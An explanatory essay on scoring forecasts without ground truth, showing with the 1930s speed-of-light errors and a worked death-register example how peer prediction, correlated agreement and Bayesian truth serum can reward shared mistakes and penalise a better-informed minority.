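# Shared false beliefs and correlated errors in peer-based scoring of forecasts

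## How can a forecast be scored if its question never resolves?

Peer-based scoring methods grade a forecaster's report by comparing it with the reports of others, without waiting for the outcome. They don't use ground truth, meaning the correct answer to the question, established independently of the forecasters. Most of these methods date from the past two decades or so and were designed for surveys, data labelling and long-range forecasting, where the correct answer may arrive decades late or never. Because the scores depend only on forecasters' reports, it matters what they reward when most forecasters hold the same false belief, called a shared misconception. Experts sometimes converge on a wrong answer, as in one unusually well-documented case from physics.

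### The speed of light, 1929 to 1950

In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, began publishing recommended values for the constants of physics, compiled from the best experiments. For the speed of light he recommended 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. By 1941 he had more data, and he used a weighted average of eight results to lower his recommendation to 299,776, again give or take 4, as Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*. Today's value is 299,792.458 km/s, which NIST's reference entry *speed of light in vacuum* lists as exact because the definition of the metre has fixed it since 1983. That definition was based on a 1972 measurement with a margin of error of about one metre per second, according to Beauchemin and Staley (2026) in *Uncertainty*.

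So the 1929 figure was right within its margin, and the 1941 figure, with more experiments behind it, was 16.5 km/s too low.

| Year | Result | Value (km/s) | Stated margin | Distance from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge, recommended | 299,796 | ±4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 | −18.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 | −16.5 |
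| 1941 | Birge, recommended | 299,776 | ±4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | +0.2 |

The miss was four times the stated margin, but that comparison makes it look slightly worse than it was, because Birge gave his margins as "probable errors". *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) explains that the true error is as likely as not to exceed the probable error. In standard deviations, the modern unit, ±4 becomes roughly ±6, and the miss comes to about 2.8 standard deviations. If the margin had been sound, an error that large would occur about once in two hundred tries.

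The close agreement among the eight results later puzzled Birge. They came from six investigators using four different methods, yet they agreed about twice as well as their own margins of error implied they should. In 1957 he passed on an explanation from his colleague Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate. A new precision instrument has faults, so its first results are far from the accepted value. The investigator fixes the faults one by one until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "then he stops", leaving any other faults uncorrected. Historians call the result a bandwagon effect. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, suspects that Birge helped to start this one, because he had proposed 299,776 ± 4 in a 1934 note, partly on preliminary data, before most of the measurements that later seemed to confirm it.

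The correction came partly from work on radar. Engineers on the British wartime radar system Oboe found that the official speed of light gave distances that were consistently off. After the war Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for land surveying, compared its distances with those surveyors had measured on the ground. He found no fault in his instruments or calculations that explained the gap, so as a last resort he worked backwards from the ground distances to the speed of light. He got 299,792.4 km/s, and then learned that Mary Jane Camplair's analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s.

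Henrion and Fischhoff give other examples in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986). Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he had relied on a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Until 1973, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but the more accurate measurements since then differ from their average by about seven standard deviations. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that Henrion and Fischhoff found error margins too small for every constant they examined except one. The exception was a ratio of two electrical standards that physicists knew should equal one, and experimenters probably nudged their results towards that value. In a much larger survey, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities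 and found disagreements of five standard deviations up to 100,000 times more often than a naive reading of the error margins would predict.

Suppose a funder in 1941 had paid physicists by how close their measurements of the speed of light were to one another's. Anderson, who reported 299,776 km/s, would have done very well, while a physicist who reported the correct value of 299,792 km/s would have come last.

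### What a proper scoring rule needs

Forecasts of elections or rain can be scored because the outcome eventually becomes known. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which computes a score from the forecast and the outcome in such a way that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real probability. The best-known example goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

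Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 0.7, she expects a score of 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects 0.01 with probability 0.7 and 0.81 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.25. Shading her report towards caution costs her too. In general, when the real probability is q, the expected score is

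(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the unavoidable penalty due to the uncertainty of the outcome, and the first is the penalty for reporting anything other than the true probability. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a report 0.1 away from the true probability adds 0.01 to the expected penalty.

That calculation used the forecaster's own belief for q. If her belief is wrong, and it rains on only 30% of such days, she still expects an honest report to score best. But her report of 0.7 averages 0.37, which is worse than the 0.21 of a better-informed colleague who reports 0.3. Scoring against the outcome therefore rewards honesty and, over enough questions, also separates well-founded beliefs from badly founded ones.

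A Brier score cannot be computed without an outcome. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, therefore scores only questions that have resolved, which is sensible but leaves out many questions that people care about. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) groups these questions by why they are hard to score. A forecast about the distant future has an answer, but the person who asked may not live to see it. A policy-maker who asks what a policy would do can never observe both what happens with it and what happens without it, so no later event settles how many deaths a lockdown prevented or how many jobs a tariff eliminated. Nobody can collect a reward after a global catastrophe, so a forecaster who cares only about the reward has reason to report that the catastrophe will not happen.

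The ordinary scoring method still works if a question has even a small chance of resolving. Multiplying the score by the probability that the question will be checked changes the stakes but not which report is best. In Lehmann's example of ten published studies, forecasters can be paid this way for predicting which ones would replicate, as long as someone may actually repeat one of them. Lehmann advises using peer-based scores only for questions where even a small chance of resolution is out of reach.

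### Other forecasters as the yardstick

When a question never resolves, forecasters can still be compared with each other. Peer prediction rewards a forecaster for how well her report predicts another participant's report. Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks for an answer and a prediction of other people's answers, and rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Reciprocal scoring, from Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another panel of skilled forecasters.

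Suppose a health ministry asks twenty epidemiologists how likely it is that its vaccination drive cut deaths by at least half, compared with no drive. No one can observe how many people would have died without the drive. Each epidemiologist has studied the figures from one district, and those figures are her *signal*, the private evidence on which she bases her report. Theorists who study these methods usually assume a *common prior*, which means that all twenty would have given the same probability before looking at any figures, so only their signals can make them differ. They often also assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one forecaster's mistakes give no information about another's. If the drive really failed but one district's figures happen to look good, that doesn't make misleading figures more likely in any other district.

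Under assumptions like these, one person's signal is evidence about other people's signals, and the payments are based on this connection. An epidemiologist who sees good figures should think it more likely that the drive worked, and therefore more likely that her colleagues also saw good figures.

These methods make honesty an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Each forecaster maximises her expected payment by being honest, *provided the others are honest too*. Proper scoring offers a stronger guarantee, because a forecaster who wants to maximise her expected score does best by being honest whatever anyone else does. A game can also have several equilibria. In the crudest version, which pays people only for matching, twenty epidemiologists who all write "90%" without looking at the evidence are also in equilibrium. Lehmann illustrates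 the incentive to give the obvious answer with a picture-labelling game, in which a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will does better to type "lynx".

Much of the work in this field tries to stop forecasters from being rewarded for answers they don't believe. This is worthwhile, because forecasters who earn nothing for effort have little reason to make any, and those paid for agreeing have a reason to hide what only they know. It is less clear whether the more elaborate payments change behaviour much in practice. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found the evidence sparse and weak, in large part because respondents struggle to understand them. Even when these methods produce honest reports, those reports state what forecasters believe, which may not match the ground truth. Prelec's stated purpose was to collect truthful *subjective* data where objective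 truth is unknowable, and most later methods have the same purpose. Reciprocal scoring comes closest to aiming at accuracy directly, since it uses the median of a skilled panel as a stand-in for the answer.

When conditional independence fails, forecasters can all be honest and still be wrong. As far as anyone knows, the physicists of the 1930s were honest too. Suppose that all the districts in the ministry's country count deaths with the same register, and the register misses most deaths in the countryside. The figures look good everywhere, whether or not the drive worked. All twenty epidemiologists study their districts carefully, honestly report something near 90%, and correctly predict what the others will say. A payment scheme designed to bring out honest reports has then worked as intended, even if the drive failed.

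### Noise that cancels and error that stays

Private noise, such as a misread column or an unrepresentative district, makes some forecasts too high and others too low, so the errors roughly cancel when a large group's forecasts are averaged. The faulty register shifts every forecast in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove its error, whether there are twenty reports or two thousand.

It helps to keep two terms apart here. A shared error is a mistake on one question that most or all forecasters make in the same direction. Correlated errors are a tendency, across many questions, for forecasters to be wrong on the same ones and in the same way. The second can be given a number. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors that average zero over many questions and have variance σ², and suppose the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The sum of their errors has n variance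 terms of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error in their average:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the group grows. If ρ is positive, only the second term shrinks, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works through a severe case in which twelve evaluators were trained so similarly that ρ is 0.9. The bracketed term is then 0.9 + 0.1/12, or about 0.91, compared with 0.08 for twelve independent evaluators. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated group. It equals n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is about 1.1 for Arbuzov's twelve. Adding more such evaluators hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of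 0.2 caps it at five. The formula is also optimistic, since it assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone is biased in the same direction on every question, that bias adds further error that averaging cannot remove.

High correlation also makes a panel look more accurate than it is. Suppose Arbuzov's twelve each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. Because their errors are correlated, their reports have a spread of only about 3 points. An observer who assumed their errors were independent would divide this spread by the square root of twelve and estimate the margin of error on their average at about 0.9 points, although the average's typical error is actually 9.5 points. Birge's ±4 depended on the same assumption. As Grégis points out, a weighted average of measurements is legitimate only if no unknown systematic error affects them.

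## What does peer prediction pay for when forecasters make the same mistake?

Two forecasters may agree because both found the right answer or because both trusted the same faulty evidence. Peer prediction rewards some form of agreement, so it matters whether the payments differ between these two cases. An example with exact numbers makes this easy to check.

Suppose the health ministry asks its twenty epidemiologists whether each of many programmes reduced deaths. Yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer. All twenty rely on the national death register, which points to the right answer for 80% of programmes. Each epidemiologist interprets the register's figures correctly 90% of the time, independently of her colleagues.

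An epidemiologist gives the right answer if the register is right and she reads it correctly (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the register is wrong and she misreads it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so she is right 74% of the time. Two epidemiologists agree if both read the register correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both misread it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. That rate is the same whether the register is right or wrong about a programme.

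An outsider joins the panel. She ignores the register and surveys households herself. She is right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the register's. She is the most accurate forecaster on the panel, but she matches a given epidemiologist only 69.2% of the time, when both are right (0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026).

### Paying for a match

The simplest payment rule is output agreement, which the picture-labelling game with the lynx also uses. The ministry pairs each forecaster with a randomly chosen colleague and pays her one dollar if their answers match and nothing if they don't. An epidemiologist earns 82 cents per question on average, and the outsider earns 69. A forecaster who knew every answer would earn only 74 cents, because her colleagues are right 74% of the time.

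Output agreement requires no assumption about how signals depend on the truth. It makes honesty worthwhile as long as each forecaster, having seen her evidence, thinks a colleague will probably give the same answer as she does. This condition holds in the register example, but not for the player who recognised the lynx and doubted that her partner would.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a poor one 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who has just had a bad experience should think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so output agreement rewards her for falsely reporting a good experience.

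### Turning a report into a prediction

Miller and colleagues fixed this by changing what the operator scores. The buyer still reports only "good" or "bad". From that report, the operator calculates the probability that another buyer, the *reference rater*, had a good experience, which is 71% after a "good" report and 54% after a "bad" one. The operator then applies a proper scoring rule to this probability, using the reference rater's actual report in place of the outcome.

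One such rule scores a report by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The disappointed buyer expects −0.69 if she reports "bad" and −0.75 if she reports "good", so she now does better by reporting honestly, even though she still thinks most people disagree with her. She doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but she has to trust the operator to do it properly. The operator has to know the prior and how people update on their evidence, as Lehmann also points out.

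The model behind the method assumes conditional independence, and it assumes that everyone knows how often each kind of product gives good and bad experiences. Later work often keeps the independence assumption. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) lists conditions for newer mechanisms, and several of them include it.

The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score requires only a weaker condition, though, which is that different signals lead to different predictions about the reference rater. This property is called stochastic relevance, and the epidemiologists' readings have it. A ministry that knows they agree 82% of the time can turn a "yes" into an 82% forecast that the reference rater also reports "yes", and then apply the Brier score from the previous section, where lower is better. The penalty is 0.18² = 0.032 if the rater says yes and 0.82² = 0.672 if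 the rater says no. An epidemiologist expects a penalty of 0.148 if she reports what she read and 0.557 if she reports the opposite, so she reports honestly.

The outsider also does best by being honest, but her expected penalty is 0.230, more than 50% higher than the epidemiologists' 0.148. Part of the gap arises because the ministry converts her report as if she had read the register. If it knew that she hadn't, it would treat her "yes" as a 69.2% forecast, and her expected penalty would fall to 0.213, which is still well above the epidemiologists'.

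The method works for register-readers because of how Miller and colleagues define a product's *type*, the hidden thing that raters report on. Two products are different types when they produce different distributions of signals. By that definition, the type the epidemiologists report on is the register's verdict. Given that verdict, their readings are independent and 90% accurate, as the model requires. The theorem therefore applies, and the ministry receives honest, careful reports about what is in the register.

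### Subtracting chance agreement

A better-known weakness of both payments is that forecasters can earn more by all answering "yes" to everything. Output agreement then pays the full dollar every time, and the penalty under the Brier version of Miller and colleagues' method falls from 0.148 to 0.032. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, call better-paid dishonest equilibria a major problem with the original method, and much of the later research is aimed at solving it.

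The most influential solution came from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, who used the fact that people usually answer more than one question. Suppose two epidemiologists both answer question A, one of them also answers B, and the other also answers C. The ministry pays each of them a dollar if their answers to A match. It then takes a dollar back if the first one's answer to B matches the second one's answer to C. These are different questions, so a match between them reveals nothing except habit. The forecasters don't know which questions will serve which purpose. On average,

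payment = (chance of a match on the same question) − (chance of a match across different questions).

People earn nothing by always saying "yes", which makes them match all the time in both comparisons, or by tossing coins, which makes them match half the time in both.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more than two answers and called their method *correlated agreement*. Answers to such questions can be close without being identical. In 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work, a three from one student was more likely when another gave a two. If only exact matches counted, students could earn more by agreeing to merge neighbouring grades. Correlated agreement therefore counts any two answers as a match if they occur together more often than expected by chance.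 For yes-or-no questions where forecasters tend to agree, this is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

In the register example, two answers to different questions match half the time. Correlated agreement therefore pays an epidemiologist 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 per question and the outsider 0.692 − 0.5 = 0.192, so the outsider earns 40% less despite being the better forecaster.

This seems to contradict a result in the original paper. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that a forecaster's pay rises with her own accuracy, provided that her peer does better than chance. But in the proof, the chance that two forecasters with accuracies p and q agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and this is correct only if their mistakes are independent given the true answer. When yes and no are equally likely, the payment then works out as

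(2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2.

Suppose the epidemiologists were still right 74% of the time but made independent mistakes. They would earn 0.115 from one another, and the outsider, scored against them, would earn 0.192, so the best forecaster would earn the most, as the theorem implies. When the epidemiologists share a register, the outsider's pay stays at 0.192 but theirs rises to 0.32, although they are no more accurate. The additional 0.205, nearly two-thirds of their income, comes entirely from their shared mistakes.

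Shnayder and colleagues' formal model has no variable for the truth, so it doesn't assume that errors are independent given the truth. It contains only the probability of each pair of signals, which is the same for every question. From these probabilities they build a table of how much more often each pair of answers occurs than it would by chance. If two epidemiologists both say "yes" on 41% of questions, against 25% by chance, the entry for two yeses is +0.16. The entry for two noes is also +0.16, and the two entries for disagreement are −0.16 each. Honest reporting earns the sum of the positive entries, 0.32. The theorem guarantees that no other joint strategy based on the same signals pays more, and that answering without looking at the evidence pays strictly less. This holds for the epidemiologists, and it would still hold if the register were no better than a coin toss, because none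 of the entries would change.

The subtraction removes any agreement two people would show even when answering different questions. This includes agreement caused by laziness and by some honest faults, such as a general tendency to say that programmes work. It doesn't remove agreement caused by a mistake in the register about one programme. If the register makes a useless malaria programme look effective, every epidemiologist becomes more likely to answer "yes" to the malaria question, but their answers about school meals don't change. This increases matches on the same question without changing matches across questions. Knowledge of the truth has the same effect, and no calculation on the reports alone can separate the two.

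### Honest mistakes and coordinated ones

Most of the literature on failures of peer prediction is about people who don't report what they believe. The simplest case is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports don't depend on the evidence, such as when everybody says "yes". Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain that these equilibria are inevitable, because "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy". A person gains nothing by looking at the evidence if nobody else's report depends on it.

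It is uncertain how often people behave this way. Gao and colleagues count three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. According to Kong and colleagues, participants in that last study told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the study was a rather unfavourable test of peer prediction, because the task took almost no effort and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

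Forecasters could also collude by all agreeing to say "yes" for no and "no" for yes, so that reports that would have matched still match. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that for any non-trivial mechanism designed without knowledge of the common prior, there are settings where such a swap pays at least as well as telling the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck consider the swap unlikely in practice because it takes so much coordination. A smaller group might also deviate together while everyone else stays honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) works through a case with 40 deviators among 100 participants.

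The table compares some of these schemes with honest reading of the register. The last two rows are for comparison.

| What the forecasters do | Right | Match a peer | Correlated agreement pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the register and reports honestly | 74% | 82% | 0.32 |
| Everyone always says "yes" | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone reads the register, then swaps "yes" and "no" | 26% | 82% | 0.32 |
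| Everyone answers by whether the programme's name has an even number of letters | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Everyone is right 74% of the time, with independent mistakes | 74% | 61.5% | 0.115 |
| The outsider, paired with honest register-readers | 90% | 69.2% | 0.192 |

The row about counting letters, which assumes that half of the names have an even number of letters, illustrates the main argument of Gao and colleagues. Their own example is students who grade each other's essays. Assessing an essay's quality takes work, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is. Length may have no connection with quality, but every grader sees the same length, so students who grade by length agree very closely while still giving different essays different grades. Correlated agreement therefore doesn't cancel their agreement. Gao and colleagues prove that, whatever the payment formula, if an operator doesn't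 know how signals are distributed and pays on reports alone, there are always settings in which every grader does better by reporting the low-effort signal. Shnayder and colleagues accept the point, call the problem seemingly pervasive, and note that models in the field exclude it by assumption. Their own mechanism is safe only if the intended signal produces more correlation than any alternative.

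The essay's length and the death register are mathematically very similar, since everyone sees them and they vary from question to question, but people believe different things about them. A student who grades by length knows that she isn't judging quality and could do better if she had a reason to. The epidemiologists think the register is their best evidence, and on most programmes it works well. The usual defences against collusion don't help here. Dasgupta and Ghosh keep forecasters from learning who their peers are, and Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference rater at random once all the reports are in. But epidemiologists who rely on the same register will repeat its errors even if they have never met.

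An honest mistake shared by some forecasters can still give someone else a reason to lie. Suppose the outsider's survey suggests that a programme worked, but she then reads the register as showing that it failed. Her survey is 90% accurate and her reading of the register is 74% accurate as a guide to the truth, so Bayes' rule gives a 76% probability that the programme worked. It also gives a 76% probability that the register does point to failure, and hence a 71% probability that a given epidemiologist will say "no". Under correlated agreement, she expects to lose 0.21 on this question if she reports her real opinion and to gain 0.21 if she says "no", so the only person with evidence against the register has a financial reason to withhold it.

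Miller and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and compare it to the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", employees who know something about what the boss will think and shade their reports accordingly. They advise asking for each kind of information separately, as a restaurant guide does with food, decor and service. The ministry could ask one question about the register and another about household surveys. That would help if several people on the panel had done surveys, but if only one had, there would be nobody to compare her with.

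### Which questions the failure falls on

There is still a good argument for using these scores, because they rank the better forecaster higher among people who use the same source, as long as that source is right more often than not. The register is right about four programmes in five, so someone who reads it well is usually right about the programmes too. A careless epidemiologist who reads the register correctly only 70% of the time would be right about 62% of programmes, against her colleagues' 74%. Her correlated-agreement score would be 0.16, against their 0.32.

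Evidence from real forecasts supports the argument. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) graded the forecasters in 14 datasets of human forecasts with five peer-based scores, including correlated agreement. For each event, they selected the top tenth of forecasters by score, or the top ten if that was more, and averaged the predictions of those who had forecast it. These averages were significantly and consistently more accurate than the results of four existing ways of combining forecasts without outcomes, and the choice among the five scores made no significant difference. If shared mistakes had dominated those datasets, selecting the people who agreed best with others should have made the forecasts worse.

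The result covers a lot of ordinary forecasting, but it comes with two limits. To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes, and forecasters who work on such questions have some chance of discovering that a source is unreliable. Nobody gets that chance with a question that never resolves. An average over a whole dataset can also hide what happens on the minority of questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. In the register example it is possible to look at those separately:

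| | Register right (80% of programmes) | Register wrong (20%) | All programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful epidemiologist is right | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Correlated agreement pays her | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Careless epidemiologist is right | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Correlated agreement pays her | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Outsider is right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correlated agreement pays her | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.192 |

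The outsider and a careful epidemiologist are equally accurate and earn the same in programmes where the register is right. Their pay differs only in the other fifth of the programmes, where the register is wrong. There the outsider is right nine times out of ten but loses an average of 0.32 per question, while a careful epidemiologist is wrong nine times out of ten and still earns the usual 0.32. Pay also ranks the epidemiologists in reverse order of accuracy in these programmes. The careless one misreads the faulty register more often, so she is right three times as often as her careful colleagues but earns half as much.

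This matters most if the ministry uses the scores to decide whom to listen to. With twenty epidemiologists and one outsider, a ministry using Wang and colleagues' selection rule would, over enough questions, choose ten epidemiologists who read the register carefully and drop the outsider. Their majority view would follow the register almost every time, so it would be right about 80% of programmes, whereas the outsider alone would have been right about 90%.

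She would also have an incentive to change her methods before that happened. Reading the register would raise her pay from 0.192 to 0.32 while lowering her accuracy from 90% to 74%, and it would probably be less work than visiting households. Adding surveyors would help, but in a large panel they would earn more than the register-readers only once they were in the majority. This is because two people who survey households independently match each other 82% of the time, as often as two register-readers do.

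## Can predictions about other people's answers expose a mistaken majority?

The outsider in the register example loses money because the ministry compares her answer only with her colleagues' answers. Under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, people also predict what share of respondents will choose each answer. A rare answer can then earn more than a common one if more people give it than predicted. This gives a well-informed minority a chance to earn more than the majority, which payments for matching don't.

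### Paying for surprise

Take a multiple-choice question. Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who choose answer k, and let ȳₖ be the average share that people predicted for it. Someone who chooses k, and who predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j, receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Prelec calls the first part the *information score*. It is positive if more people chose her answer than the group predicted, and negative if fewer did. The second part, the *prediction score*, measures the accuracy of her forecast of everyone's answers. It is zero if she got the shares exactly right and negative otherwise. The operator chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the prediction score counts. The average ȳₖ is geometric, so very low predictions pull it down further than they would an ordinary average. Using a geometric average also makes the group's scores add up to zero when α = 1.

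The best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). Most people say yes, probably because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Some invented numbers show how the scoring works. Suppose everyone starts with a 75% probability that Philadelphia is the capital. Everyone also knows that 98% of people would say "yes" if it were, and that 80% would say "yes" even if it weren't, because only one person in five would remember evidence for another city. By Bayes' rule, a person who remembers no such evidence puts the probability at 79% and predicts that 94% of people will say "yes". A person who does remember some puts the probability at 23% and predicts that 84% will say "yes".

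In fact, 80% say "yes", while the average prediction is 92%. The information score is −0.14 for "yes" and +1.03 for "no". With α = 1, the prediction score subtracts 0.12 from the total for people who said "yes" and 0.01 from the total for those who said "no".

Nobody knew this beforehand, so the scores people expected also matter. A person who believes "yes" expects an information score of about zero for answering "yes" and −0.64 for answering "no". A person who believes "no" expects +0.54 for answering "no" and −0.10 for answering "yes" with the majority. Each treats her own opinion as evidence that it is common, and so expects other people to underestimate how common it is. As a result, even people who expect to be in the minority expect to score higher by answering honestly.

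The incentive to answer honestly varies in strength. The notes on Prelec's theory in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describe an honest person's expected pay as the average amount by which her answer shifts a peer's belief about how common each answer is. If everyone already knows how common each answer is, her answer doesn't shift that belief, so honest and dishonest answers earn almost the same pay. The incentive also weakens when people give the same answer for different reasons.

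### Choosing the answer that beats its forecast

Prelec and colleagues adapted this payment method to decide which answer is right. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the option that gets more votes than the group predicted. In the example, "yes" gets 80% of the votes against a predicted 92%, and "no" gets 20% against a predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no".

Prelec and colleagues show that giving more weight to confident people can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They model two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In both models, two-thirds of people say "yes" with 67% confidence and one-third say "no" with 83% confidence, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. But people's predictions about others' answers differ between the two models.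 On average, they expect 81% to say "yes" to Philadelphia and 42% to say "yes" to Columbia.

The theorem behind the rule covers yes-or-no questions and assumes two possible worlds, one for each answer. In the Philadelphia example, people know that 98% would vote "yes" in one world and 80% in the other, but they don't know which world they live in. Each person therefore predicts an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The actual share is 80%, the lower of the two, so the average prediction for "yes" must be too high and the average prediction for "no" too low.

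For this to work every time, an answer must get more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. That follows from how people vote. They choose an answer when their evidence makes it probable enough, so each vote is itself a piece of evidence for that answer. Bayes' rule gives

(vote share if the answer is true) / (vote share if it is false) = (odds that it is true, given one vote for it) / (odds beforehand).

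A vote raises the odds, so the ratio is greater than one. For "no" in the Philadelphia example, the left side is 20% divided by 2%, or 10. On the right side, one "no" vote also multiplies the odds against Philadelphia by 10, from 1 to 3 to 10 to 3. The argument holds when the majority is right in both worlds, and also when, as here, the majority says "yes" in both and is wrong in one.

It needs a large group, a common prior and conditional independence. People must also know how the vote would go in each possible world, which is a lot to ask. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out that if people understood all of that, it would be easiest to ask them directly for the vote shares in the two worlds. According to Lehmann, researchers could use the truth serum's two questions to check whether people share a prior, but no study has reported doing so, and public datasets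 suggest that priors often differ a great deal.

However, the rule can still work when people's predictions are somewhat careless. Suppose people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. In the example, the majority then predicts 98% and the minority 80%, so the average is 94% and the rule still picks "no". But people who find the question too hard and guess 50% push the result back towards the majority's answer.

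### When the error is the expected answer

Now suppose that nobody has heard of Harrisburg. Everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will. The information score is ln(1/1), which is zero, and the prediction score is also zero. A group in which everyone knew the right answer, and expected everyone else to know it, would get the same scores. If the mistaken people expected 10% of the group to disagree, and nobody did, each would earn an information score of ln(1/0.9), or +0.11.

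A minority that knows the truth is not enough by itself to expose a mistaken majority. In the first three rows of the table below, 95% of people hold the false belief, and only their predictions about other people's answers change from row to row. Within each row, everyone makes the same prediction.

| Share who hold the false belief | Share everyone predicts | Information score, wrong answer | Information score, right answer | The rule picks |
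|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | −0.04 | +1.61 | the right answer |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 95% | 80% | +0.17 | −1.39 | the wrong answer |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | nobody gives it | neither |

In the third row, the false belief is more common than people realise, perhaps because each believer feels she reached it by her own reasoning and so expects more disagreement than there is. The 5% who are right each score ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, while the other 95% each score ln(0.95/0.80) = +0.17.

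So the rule exposes a popular error only if some people answer correctly and the group overestimates support for the error. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on language models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They state the condition slightly differently, requiring that some respondents know the truth and anticipate the majority's mistake. That helps, but the group's overestimate can come mostly from the majority's predictions of its own support. In the Philadelphia example, the people who say "yes" predict 94%, so "no" would still win even if the minority's average prediction for "yes" were as low as 25%.

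The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone is right and someone makes a rare error. Imagine 100 geographers, of whom 99 correctly name Harrisburg and one says Philadelphia. All of them predict that only one person in a thousand would say Philadelphia. Philadelphia then has ten times its predicted support, so the rule picks it, and the geographer who chose it earns an information score of +2.30. Real experts may not allow for the occasional slip as perfect reasoners would, and when predicted support is close to zero, a single mistaken vote can decide the result.

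The epidemiologists' register fails the condition in a less obvious way. Suppose a programme did nothing, but the register shows it as a success. About 90% of the epidemiologists read the register correctly and say "yes", and they expect 82% of their colleagues to agree. The other 10% misread it, say "no" and expect only 18% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 76% and the actual share is 90%, so the rule picks "yes", which is wrong. The truth serum gives the wrong answer an information score of +0.24 and the right one −0.74.

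The theorem is still correct here, but its two worlds are "the register shows success" and "the register shows failure". Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits incomplete or misleading evidence may be wrong, and they suggest adding "given current evidence" to the question. That wording makes the rule's answer defensible, but the ministry wanted to know whether the programme had worked.

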